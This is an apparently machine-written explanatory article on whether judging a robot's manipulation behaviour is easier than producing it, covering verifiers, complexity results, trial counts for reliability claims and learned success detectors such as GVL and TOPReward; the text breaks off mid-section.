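# The generator–verifier gap for robot behaviour: whether judging what a robot did is easier than doing it

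## What it means to produce and to check robot behaviour

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing good work and telling good work from bad. In mathematics and programming the gap is often wide. A proof that took a mathematician a year may take a computer a few seconds to check, and a programmer can quickly test whether a function returns the right values. AI developers make heavy use of this gap by having a model generate many attempts, keeping those that pass an automatic check, and training the next model on them.

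For robots that handle physical objects, it is an open question whether judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it. After a robot loads a dishwasher, for example, a person or a program has to examine the loaded dishwasher, some video and a log of joint positions to work out whether the job went well.

### Policies, action chunks and rollouts

A policy is the program that picks a robot's actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. Much current work concerns one kind of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly generates motor commands. The term dates from RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. *Vision-Language-Action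 Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, also distinguishes models by their output: a vision-language model processes pictures and text, a world model predicts what the scene will look like next, and only a policy moves the arm.

In the notation of Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, the policy is

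$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

Here $I_t$ denotes the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the instruction and $q_t$ the robot's reading of its own joints. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a run of $H$ consecutive actions that the policy outputs at once. Chunks are now standard in robot manipulation because they reduce the build-up of small errors that comes from choosing a new action at every step. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA whose chunks hold 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out roughly the first 20 before it takes new images and gets another chunk, so it moves for about 0.4 seconds at a time using outdated images.

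A rollout is the sequence of states and actions that results from running the policy for one full attempt at a task. Trajectory is a more general term that also covers attempts a person steered by remote control. The precision tasks that Xu and colleagues studied last 30 to 120 seconds, or 1,500 to 6,000 control steps. At twenty steps per chunk, each rollout contains 75 to 300 chunks. Success usually depends on a stretch of 5 to 20 seconds within the rollout.

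### A robot plugs in a charger

In one common test, a robot arm holds a phone charger in front of a wall socket and is instructed to plug it in. *ManiSkill2* (2023) includes a simulated version, and *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the task among 36 everyday tasks that depend on physical contact. Xiang, Wang and colleagues trained each of four policies on 100 demonstrations of the task, then gave each policy 30 attempts on a real arm. The best policy succeeded 6 times and the others between 2 and 4 times. The human demonstrators, who used a hand-held gripper and relied only on the wrist camera's picture and their sense of touch, took 7.3 seconds on average.

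In most of the failures, the policy did not align the pins with the holes. The charger's body hides its pins from the wrist camera, and the policies did not feel around for the holes as a person would. In some runs, a policy kept pushing even though the pins had missed the holes and the outlet was blocking them. In others, the pins were aligned, but the policy stopped with the charger only partly inserted.

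Other set-ups make the task much easier. Xu and colleagues used a power strip and began their test episodes just before the insertion. Their VLA was already fairly reliable from that point, and further practice made it about three times faster. In *HexaShell* (2026), a language model that operates the robot by writing code passed 9 of 30 episodes unaided and 28 of 30 with 61 lines of written advice from earlier runs. Because the difficulty of plugging in a charger depends so much on the set-up, any comparison between doing the task and judging it has to use the same set-up for both.

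### Verifiers and the questions they answer

A verifier is anything that judges such behaviour. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 of them, write it as a map:

$$\text{verifier}: (\text{context}, \text{candidate}) \mapsto \text{score}.$$

The context holds the observations, the goal and possibly a written instruction. The score can be a yes or no, a number, several numbers or a probability distribution. The candidate varies most and can be the next chunk of motion towards the socket, a complete rollout, or the policy itself, which a tester scores by running it many times. The judge can be a person, a written rule, a trained network or a signal from inside the policy.

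A verifier can check several different things about the charger. A success detector checks whether the plug is in. A progress estimator returns a figure for how far along the robot is at each moment of the attempt, say 0.6 when the pins touch the holes. A verifier can also predict whether the next motion will work. This means scoring something that has not happened yet, and the score depends on who carries on afterwards, since a half-inserted charger is a better position for a skilled policy than for a clumsy one. Damage needs a separate check, because the robot can crack the socket and still insert the charger perfectly.

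Writers often call all of this "reward". A reward model is a learned verifier whose score is used to train, filter or select robot behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 such methods by the question each is used to answer. Some output a probability of success, some a percentage of completion, some a preference between two attempts, and some the policy's expected future return. These numbers may look alike but move in opposite directions. If the arm has missed the holes and backs off to line up again, a score based on closeness to the finished state drops, while the chance of eventual success rises.

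### What the proof checker has and the charger lacks

Lean is a program in which mathematicians write proofs in a formal language. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean treats every theorem as a type and every proof as a term of that type, and that a small trusted core checks each detail. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the value the programmer expects. Both kinds of check work from a complete record and apply an exact criterion. They also take little compute, and anyone can rerun them.

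Checking proofs in Lean can still take substantial time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) needed about 420 seconds to check 1,024 candidate proofs on 64 parallel workers. That is only 0.4 seconds of elapsed time per proof, but checking took up about 40% of each step in training their model. Their limit of 60 seconds per proof also excluded valid proofs. When they gave the timed-out proofs more time, 58.1% of those that then received a verdict were valid. Lean also establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement, so a person still has to decide whether that statement captures the intended theorem. For software, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that ruling out security holes in a program can be harder than writing it.

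With those reservations, the charger task compares badly on every count.

The video record of what a robot did is incomplete. Xiang and colleagues found that the wrist camera's picture can leave it unclear whether the charger is fully in, and ordinary video does not record the force on the pins. Small details can decide the outcome. In *HexaShell*, the charger failed to go in on all 13 tries in which it tilted by three degrees or more, and nothing in the images showed this rule.

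ContactBench counts an attempt as successful if the charger "does not noticeably move when pushed further toward the outlet". This criterion is inexact because the judge has to decide what "noticeably" means. Checking it also takes a small act of manipulation, since somebody has to push the charger. The criterion is a proxy for whether the phone would get electricity, which is what its owner wants. The benchmark can't measure that directly because its outlets are 3D-printed plastic and carry no current.

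Each verdict on a robot's behaviour requires a physical attempt, which takes time and wears the hardware. Xu and colleagues trained on 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, and a person marked each episode as a success or a failure.

Nobody can repeat a robot's attempt exactly. Just to match starting positions across policies, Xiang and colleagues fixed the outlet to a board with Velcro and guided the operator's hand with a rendered overlay on a camera picture. An attempt can also change the objects. Peak force at the wrist exceeded 40 newtons in 40% to 83% of the charger runs, depending on the policy, whereas plugging into the two real outlets they measured took about 5 to 37 newtons. A wrong proof does no harm before it is checked, but a wrong push has already happened by the time anyone judges it. This is why Wan and colleagues list the need for early verdicts among the reasons robot verifiers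 are hard to build.

Checking is easier in simulation because the physics engine holds the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can test whether the robot succeeded. The simulated charger task in *RobotWorld* (2026) requires the charger to be in the socket region, at a depth that meets a 1.5-centimetre threshold, and pointing within 10 degrees of the specified axis. The robot must then return to its home position. On a real robot, the same test needs an estimate of the charger's position from sensors, and errors in that estimate can make the verdict wrong.

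### What people do with a verdict

Robot learning uses verdicts in five main ways.

- To filter data. MimicGen, one of the systems in the survey by Wan and colleagues, adapts a handful of human demonstrations to new object positions, runs thousands of trials in simulation and keeps the ones that pass the success check.
- To rank policies. The "6 out of 30" above is a verdict on a policy, built from thirty verdicts on rollouts. A project named RoboArena instead shows people pairs of attempts, without telling them which policy made which, and turns their preferences into a ranking.
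- To choose actions. The policy proposes several chunks, a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the best.
- To supply rewards. In reinforcement learning the policy practises and shifts towards whatever scored well. Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise, and suggest that reward models and progress prediction could take over some of the human's work.
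- To stop the robot. A monitor named SAFE computes a running failure score from the policy's internal features and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that its developers set using successful rollouts.

The same verifier can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. A filter can take a minute over each video and discard the doubtful ones with little loss, but a monitor has to react before the arm has finished pushing. Choosing among candidates only requires putting them in the right order, as Liang and colleagues observe, so uniformly inflated scores do no harm. Errors matter more in a reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour scored highly by mistake.

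### Why the size of the gap matters

Training by feedback relies on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues in 2018, that for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. By "easier" they meant requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to computer science's formal measures of difficulty. If the assumption holds, people can train machines to do things that people could not do themselves, and those machines can help people judge the next, more capable ones. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect human or machine feedback to keep up as robots improve.

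In experiments by Xu and colleagues, half of the trained policy's episodes on the critical part of an Ethernet-plugging task were faster than every human demonstration, and a human operator still judged the results. That is encouraging, but the task has a short wait and a definite end state. With the charger, whether judging is easier depends on what the judge can see and do. A judge who has only the wrist camera's picture faces the same ambiguity that led some policies to stop too soon. A judge who can push on the charger, or wait to see whether the phone starts charging, has information that the policy lacked when it let go.

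## Why checking is often easier than producing, and what that depends on

The usual argument that checking is easier than producing comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem as its input grows. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a fast algorithm can check.

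Graph colouring is a standard example. The task is to colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A finished colouring is the certificate. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, check colourings with a single loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each link. Nobody has found a fast way to produce a colouring for every network that has one, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. That belief, written P ≠ NP, formalises the idea that checking can be much easier than producing.

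### Finding a path and checking one

Motion planning is one robot problem where the argument holds. In *Definition of basic motion planning*, the planner knows the exact shape of the robot and of every obstacle. It must find a continuous, collision-free path from a start configuration to a goal configuration, or correctly report that none exists. A configuration is a full list of the robot's joint positions, so the path of a seven-joint arm is a curve through a seven-dimensional space.

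To check a given path, a program moves along it in small steps, computes where each part of the arm is, and tests whether any part overlaps an obstacle. With 1,000 steps, 10 arm parts and 100 obstacles, that takes a million overlap tests, and doubling the number of obstacles doubles the number of tests. The steps have to be small enough that the program doesn't miss a collision with a thin obstacle between two steps.

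Finding a path is much harder than checking one in the worst case. Reif proved the general problem PSPACE-hard in 1979, and Canny later showed that it lies in PSPACE (LaValle, 2020, *Lower bounds for motion planning*). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. The difficulty comes mostly from the robot's number of degrees of freedom, $d$. Canny's algorithm takes time on the order of $n^{d^4}$, where $n$ measures the complexity of the surroundings (Solovey, 2020, *Complexity of Planning*), so the exponent for a seven-joint arm is 2,401.

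Moving obstacles make planning harder still. Reif and Sharir proved in *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* that planning in three dimensions with a speed limit is PSPACE-hard, even for a robot with a fixed number of degrees of freedom. Checking gets hardly any harder, because the program only has to look up where each obstacle is at each moment.

These results describe the worst case, and Solovey points out that many everyday instances are easy. The results also depend on how one states the problem. LaValle notes that if robots never have more than $2^{1000}$ degrees of freedom, motion planning falls into P, since $d$ is then a constant, but he adds that this has no practical value. Engineers often use sampling-based planners, which draw random configurations, discard those that collide and link the rest into a graph. Such planners cannot prove that no path exists, but they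 work well by running the fast collision check repeatedly.

Some problems may also lack a short certificate. In the Warehouseman's problem, which is PSPACE-hard, rectangles must slide past one another in a crowded rectangular room, and some instances may need an enormous number of moves. Even though each move is quick to check, a solution that long would take a long time to read. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* finds the same distinction in abstract one-player puzzles, where the hard cases are NP-complete (the hardest kind within NP) if play is bounded and PSPACE-complete if it is not.

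The difficulty of checking also depends on the claim being checked. It is easy to check that a path is collision-free and shorter than two metres, but checking that it is the shortest possible path requires showing that no shorter collision-free path exists. Canny proved that finding the shortest path in three dimensions is NP-hard.

So far the map has been exact. In *Hardness of 3D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty*, Shimanuki and Axelrod let the faces of the obstacles vary according to a normal distribution, as if noisy sensors had located them. Finding a path with close to the lowest collision risk is then NP-hard, even if the planner starts with a small graph that contains the answer. Ordinary graph search fails because the risk added by the second half of a path depends on the first half. For example, a robot that has already passed close to an obstacle adds little risk by passing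 it again.

A program can still check a given path quickly. It surrounds each obstacle with a region, called a "shadow", that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the path stays out of the shadow, the chance of hitting that obstacle is at most $\varepsilon$. This check overestimates the risk, so it rejects some safe paths. Checking remains easier than planning here, but only because the program doesn't have to compute the exact risk.

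### Problems that are easier to produce than to check

NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is a biased sample. The classical argument therefore shows that producing a solution is often harder than checking one when checking is easy. This is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier in general.

Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The producer can stay within cases it can handle, while the verifier may have to judge any input. For example, a robot can put a glass down in the middle of a table without a theory of balance, but a verifier might have to judge from a picture whether a glass with nearly half its base over the edge will stay up. That depends on the glass's weight distribution and on whether anybody bumps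 the table.

The verifier can reject doubtful cases, such as every glass near the edge, and ask the robot to try again, though this also rejects some good attempts. The producer can also supply evidence, such as a proof that its program stops. For yes-or-no problems, checking can't be harder than solving, since a verifier can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. But solving the problem only shows whether a solution exists, and a robot's verifier usually has to judge one particular attempt.

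Refusing to judge doubtful attempts does little harm when the robot can easily propose more candidates, but it biases an estimate of how often a policy succeeds, because those attempts are left out. It also doesn't protect against a bad attempt that looks good.

Confirming one specific fault is also much easier than confirming that there are none. A judge can check a claim that the robot scratched the worktop by looking at the spot, but has to inspect the whole kitchen to confirm that the robot damaged nothing. An assistant that points out faults makes the judge's work easier, but finding and fixing those faults doesn't prove that none are left.

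Some household tasks have no exact criterion for success. "Tidy the room the way I like it" isn't a problem in NP or any other complexity class until somebody defines what counts as tidy, and more computing power doesn't remove the need for that definition.

### Trajectories, plans and policies

How much work checking takes also depends on what is being judged. A trajectory is a single course of events. A plan fixes the robot's actions in advance, perhaps with some branches, but not their results. A policy must specify an action for every situation the robot might meet.

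If each action has only one possible result, a plan produces exactly one trajectory, and checking the plan is as easy as checking that trajectory. Stechly and colleagues describe how to do this in classical planning, where each action has preconditions and effects. A program follows the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, and checks whether the final state meets the goal.

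Chance makes this harder. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan "dig, then build" therefore succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = 37.5\%.$$

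Evaluating the plan means adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that reach the goal. The simplest way to find the best two-step plan is to do this for all four possible plans. The best is "build, then build again", which has a 43.75% chance of reaching the goal. Both jobs grow quickly with the number of steps. With 20 steps there are about a million possible plans, and a single plan can have a huge number of possible trajectories.

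For compactly described domains, Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete and that deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete. PP is a class closely related to counting problems, and NP<sup>PP</sup> amounts here to guessing a plan and then doing a PP evaluation of it. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) finds more generally that if evaluating plans is complete for some class, finding one is typically complete for "NP with that class as its checker". As far as anyone knows, finding a plan is therefore still harder than checking one, but checking is no longer computationally easy.

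For plans with loops, evaluating a plan and finding one are both PSPACE-complete, so the difference disappears. These plans come closest to a robot policy that keeps looking and acting.

All of this concerns exact answers, which are hard to get partly because a plan's success probability may be only slightly above or below the required level. An estimate can be made by running the plan many times and counting the successes. The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of possible trajectories.

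Running the policy helps most when the robot can't see the full state of the world. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot's observations give only partial information about a hidden state. Shimanuki and Axelrod note that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps and undecidable otherwise, so no algorithm can solve every case. An evaluator who can run the policy and recognise success at the end doesn't have to solve the POMDP.

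Judging a policy may be much harder for an evaluator who has only recordings of a *different* policy. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it is attractive in robotics because trying out a new policy is slow and can be dangerous. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, proved that methods that don't model the environment face fundamental limits when the policy under evaluation depends on its whole history. They also showed that fitting a model avoids some of those limits. They left open one case with a model, which Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, showed to be intractable.

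Jajoo's example is a robot moving down one of two lanes that look identical. At each step, the robot can carry on or take one of two gates, one leading to the upper lane and the other to the lower. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in the upper lane and 3/4 in the lower. The only unknown is which lane the robot enters if it carries on at the first step. The policy being evaluated always carries on, so its success rate is either 25% or 75%.

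The recordings come from a policy that often takes gates, and a gate erases any trace of the first step. With 24 steps, only about one recorded episode in 22,000 contains no gate, so the best possible estimator needs 143,982 recordings to be right 90% of the time, compared with 43 when there are four steps. Seven runs of the policy itself would be enough for any number of steps.

In this example, producing good behaviour is trivial, but judging the "always carry on" policy from the recordings is hard. A robot that takes the lower gate and then carries on succeeds 75% of the time whatever the unknown lane is, and no policy can do better.

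The Lean proof checker accepts Jajoo's main proofs, but the example is a deliberate worst case, and Jajoo does not present it as typical of navigation. However, the example relies on the recorded policy's choices depending on its own earlier actions, which is often true of robot data. Human operators' choices usually depend on their own earlier actions too.

### How many trials a reliability claim takes

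Even with fresh runs, evaluating a policy costs far more than checking a trajectory. Suppose someone wants to support the claim that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a single failure would be at most $0.99^n$. The tester needs this to be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

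So the claim requires 299 trials, all successful. A single failure raises the requirement to 473. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure. ContactBench's charger test gives each policy 30 attempts. Even if all 30 succeeded, they would only support a failure rate below about 9.5%.

A policy that fails on average once in 200 attempts, half the rate the claim allows, still has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

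On the precision tasks of Xu and colleagues, 299 trials would take 2.5 to 10 hours of robot motion, not counting scene resets. Their training took at most about three times as many episodes, so the robot time needed to show that a policy is reliable can be comparable to the time needed to improve it.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, and that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge mistakes one failure in five for a success, a policy that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time, and the tester needs 373 clean trials instead of 299.

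### Measuring the gap

The gap becomes measurable if a verifier helps choose what the robot does. Suppose each candidate from a policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the policy produces $k$ independent candidates. An oracle verifier, which is always right, finds a good candidate whenever there is one:

$$S_{\text{oracle}}(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A real verifier accepts a good candidate with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$. It accepts a random candidate with probability $q = pa+(1-p)b$. Among the accepted candidates, the share of good ones is the verifier's precision, $pa/q$. If the robot picks at random from the accepted candidates, or from all of them when the verifier accepts none, it succeeds with probability

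$$S(k) = \bigl[1-(1-q)^k\bigr]\frac{pa}{q} + (1-q)^k\,\frac{p(1-a)}{1-q}.$$

If a policy succeeds 30% of the time, picking from five candidates with a perfect verifier raises the success rate to 83%. With a verifier that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, the rate is about 62%.

| Candidates | Oracle verifier | Real verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 61.5% |
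| 10 | 97.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 65.9% |

The oracle approaches 100%, while the real verifier levels off at its precision, 66%. Generating more than about ten candidates adds almost nothing, because by then the robot nearly always has an accepted candidate, and a third of the candidates the verifier accepts are bad.

One measure of a verifier is the share of the possible improvement it delivers, $(S(k)-p)/(S_{\text{oracle}}(k)-p)$. For five candidates, this share is 59%. A verifier that accepts good and bad candidates equally often scores zero.

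The ratio $a/b$ determines where the curve levels off. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, $a/b$ is 4.5. Making the verifier accept every success would raise the ceiling only from 66% to 68%, while cutting its false positive rate from 20% to 5% would raise it to 89%. If the policy succeeded only 1% of the time, the original verifier's precision would be just 4%, because it would accept far more bad candidates than good ones.

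Real candidates are rarely independent. If a policy has misjudged where the socket's holes are, all five of its proposed motions may miss. In the extreme case, all candidates succeed in 30% of situations and all fail in the other 70%, so even an oracle verifier can't raise the success rate above 30%. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one can also raise or lower the success rate, depending on how well the scores track success.

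### When verification helps language models

Research on language models provides the closest comparison because the correct answers are known and trials are easy to run. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's solutions without seeing reference answers.

On easy problems, the judges were better mainly at recognising correct solutions. Based on individual cases, Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct solutions to hard problems because their own answers are wrong. Checking this way requires much of the work of producing a solution.

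The ability to catch mistakes depended more on which model had made them. One of the larger judges, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. The weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas the strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In the formula above, $b$ was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution was correct by about 3 for the weak model and by only 1.2 for the strong one.

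Verification therefore helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut the lead of a 27-billion-parameter model over a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. On very hard problems, a stronger verifier made little difference. Newer models may well score differently, but the pattern suggests a risk that, as robot policies improve, their remaining failures will look more like successes.

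Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could check its own work. In a loop of up to 15 rounds, the model proposed solutions to arithmetic puzzles, graph colourings and block-stacking plans and then criticised them. In most of these domains the loop made results worse, largely because the model rejected its own correct answers. An external program that always judged correctly improved results substantially, and most of the benefit remained when that program gave no feedback and GPT-4 just tried again. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment illustrates a limit of the classical argument. A graph colouring can be checked with little computation, but a neural network that judges one doesn't necessarily carry out that check.

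A verifier can be worth having even if judging is no easier than producing. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares training a language model to imitate $n$ correct solutions from an expert with training it on verdicts on $n$ of its own attempts. With solutions up to $H$ tokens long, the shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks like $H/\sqrt{n}$ for imitation in the worst case, and like $H/n$ for training on verdicts.

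The proof requires the model's attempts to vary in quality, with a reasonable share of them better than its average, so that a verifier can pick out the better ones. It doesn't assume that verifying is easier than generating. Robot developers face a similar choice between collecting more demonstrations and judging more of the robot's own attempts. The result doesn't carry over directly to robots, because pushing a plug towards a socket doesn't always have the same effect, unlike adding a token to a text.

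## Who or what can judge a robot's behaviour

To find out whether a robot has plugged in a charger, someone can look at the socket, write a test for a computer to run, show the video to a neural network, or read off a quantity the policy already computes. *No Free Checker*, by Wan and colleagues, sorts roughly 150 verifiers into these four families, called human, rule-based, learned and model-intrinsic. It compares them on availability, which is how cheaply, how early and how often a verdict comes, and credibility, which is how much a high score reveals about the task. Its main claim, which the title refers to, is that credibility falls as availability rises.

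### People

A person can label a video of the robot a success or a failure, or choose the better of two videos. In reward sketching, the annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the video's timeline to show how far the task has progressed at each frame. A supervisor can also watch the robot live and take over the controls when it is about to go wrong. By taking over, the supervisor judges the policy's next action to be wrong, and the correction gives the policy an example of what to do in that situation.

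A person's approval is the most direct evidence that a robot did what somebody wanted, because people can judge its behaviour against the intention behind an instruction as well as the wording. But raters sometimes contradict one another, which is why *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) reports human accuracy of around 88% for tasks in a simulated house.

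Human verdicts also take a lot of labour. For six real-robot tasks that involved inserting or removing gears, Du and colleagues had people label each of 101,789 demonstrations for every task, more than 600,000 labels in total. Developers therefore often collect human verdicts once and use them to train a verifier that needs less human labour.

### Written rules

A rule-based verifier checks numbers that describe the world against a prewritten criterion. The simplest kind is the goal predicate, a true-or-false test on the final state. For "put the bowl on the plate", it might test whether the bowl touches the plate and whether their centres are less than three centimetres apart. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, scores policies this way. Each check takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer for the same state. SimpleVLA-RL, a training method for vision-language-action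 models, uses the true-or-false result of each episode as its only reward.

Other rules cover the whole run and return a number. Suppose the gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table. Closing at 0.10 metres satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.15, while closing at 0.30 metres violates it with a margin of −0.05. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when.

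If a simulated run passes, the criterion certainly holds in the simulator. The criterion may still describe the task poorly, since a robot that throws the bowl onto the plate passes the test above. Wan and colleagues point out that a mistake in a benchmark's predicate affects every result from that benchmark, and that researchers report the predicate's error rate far less often than the policy's success rate.

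Language models can write the rules too. Eureka generates reward functions as code, trains a policy with each, and keeps the ones whose policies perform best on the simulator's own measure of the task. Code-as-Monitor generates checks to run while the robot works but tests only whether their code executes, so a check can run without errors and still test for the wrong thing.

Goal predicates don't carry over to real robots, which have to estimate each object's pose (its position and orientation), usually from camera images. Suppose a charger counts as inserted at a depth of 15 millimetres, and the depth estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. A charger that stops 2 millimetres short will pass about one time in four. Raising the threshold to 20 millimetres cuts this to about 1%, but the test also rejects 95% of the chargers that went in exactly 15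 millimetres. If the robot's hand hides the charger, the errors may be much larger.

Rules about the robot's own body transfer better, because sensors in the joints measure its position directly. For the state of other objects, developers usually use a learned judge. ConRFT, a method for training on real robots, replaces the simulator's predicate with a classifier trained on human-labelled demonstrations.

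### Signals from the policy itself

The methods of judging that take the fewest resources use quantities that the robot's own models already compute. SAFE, the failure monitor mentioned earlier, only adds a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input. MG-Select measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when it hides the instruction and the robot's state from the policy, and favours actions that depend strongly on those inputs. VIPER scores a run by the probability that a video-prediction model trained on expert recordings assigns to the footage.

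These signals are available throughout the run, sometimes before anything has visibly gone wrong. A high score shows that the behaviour is normal by the model's standards, which is only indirect evidence that the robot is doing the task correctly. A policy that has learned to push the charger at the wrong part of the socket may still produce consistent actions and familiar internal features. Wan and colleagues consider this the main limitation of this family of signals.

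SAFE has a firmer basis than most of these methods because its developers trained the extra network on rollouts with known outcomes. That training also means SAFE takes more effort than it appears to, because developers have to refit monitors of this kind for each new policy, as Liang and colleagues note.

### A yes or no for each clip

Learned judges are the largest family in the survey. Most are vision-language models that receive a video and a written task, and they differ mainly in which question they answer.

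The most direct approach to judging a robot is to ask whether it succeeded. Du and colleagues treat this as visual question answering (VQA) and call their version SuccessVQA. They cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, reduce each clip to eight frames, and add a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" Human raters mark when the task first succeeds. If they disagree, a majority vote decides whether the run succeeded, and the median of their marks gives the time. A clip is labelled "yes" if it ends in a successful state and "no" otherwise. Du and colleagues then train Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, to give these answers.

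A separate rule combines the clip verdicts into one verdict for the whole run. For the gears, the first clip has to be a "no" and the last a "yes", so a gear that was already in place doesn't count as the robot's work. For the simulated house, where some instructions ask for a behaviour rather than a final state, a "yes" on any clip is enough.

The choice of rule matters as much as the network. Under the single-"yes" rule, a robot that puts a cup on the shelf and then knocks it off can still pass. The chance of wrongly passing a failed run also grows with its length. If the network wrongly labels 2% of clips "yes" and these errors are independent, a failed run of 20 clips has a 33% chance of passing. The first-and-last rule avoids this problem but ignores everything in between.

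### Percentages for shuffled frames

A yes or no at the end of a long attempt gives a learning robot little guidance about which parts went well. Estimates of progress throughout the attempt give more. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that when a vision-language model is shown a video and asked for a completion percentage at each frame, it returns steadily rising numbers for nearly every video, including failures. The researchers suggest that training on ordered video leads models to rely on the order of the frames.

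Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes that cue by shuffling the frames. It works as follows.

1. A program picks 30 frames from the video and puts them in random order.
2. The model receives the task description and the true first frame as a reference point. Without this frame, the direction of time would often be ambiguous, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing in reverse.
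3. The model gives each shuffled frame a percentage from 0 to 100, with its earlier answers in view so that the numbers stay consistent.
4. The program puts the frames and their percentages back in chronological order.

In a good demonstration, the percentages should now rise. Ma and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation between the scores and the frames' true order, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. If four frames score 10, 40, 35 and 80, only the middle two are out of order and the correlation is 0.8.

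GVL also uses this correlation to detect success, accepting a run if the correlation exceeds 0.5. The reasoning is that failed runs often contain repeated or irregular movements, whose frames are hard to sort. But this tests how orderly the run looks, so a robot that smoothly carries the cup to the wrong shelf could pass, while one that succeeds on its third try could fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure suits tasks with a single natural order of frames and may not work for wiping or stirring. The method also needs the finished video, so it can't be used to stop a robot partway through.

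### The probability of "True"

GVL depends on a model that can write down sensible numbers, and smaller open models are bad at this. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid the problem by not asking for a number. Their prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. It asks whether the statement is true and stops where the answer should begin. At that point a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. TOPReward takes the logarithm of the probability of "True":

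$$r_t = \log P(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

Repeating this for longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve. The method needs no extra training, but each point requires another pass through the model.

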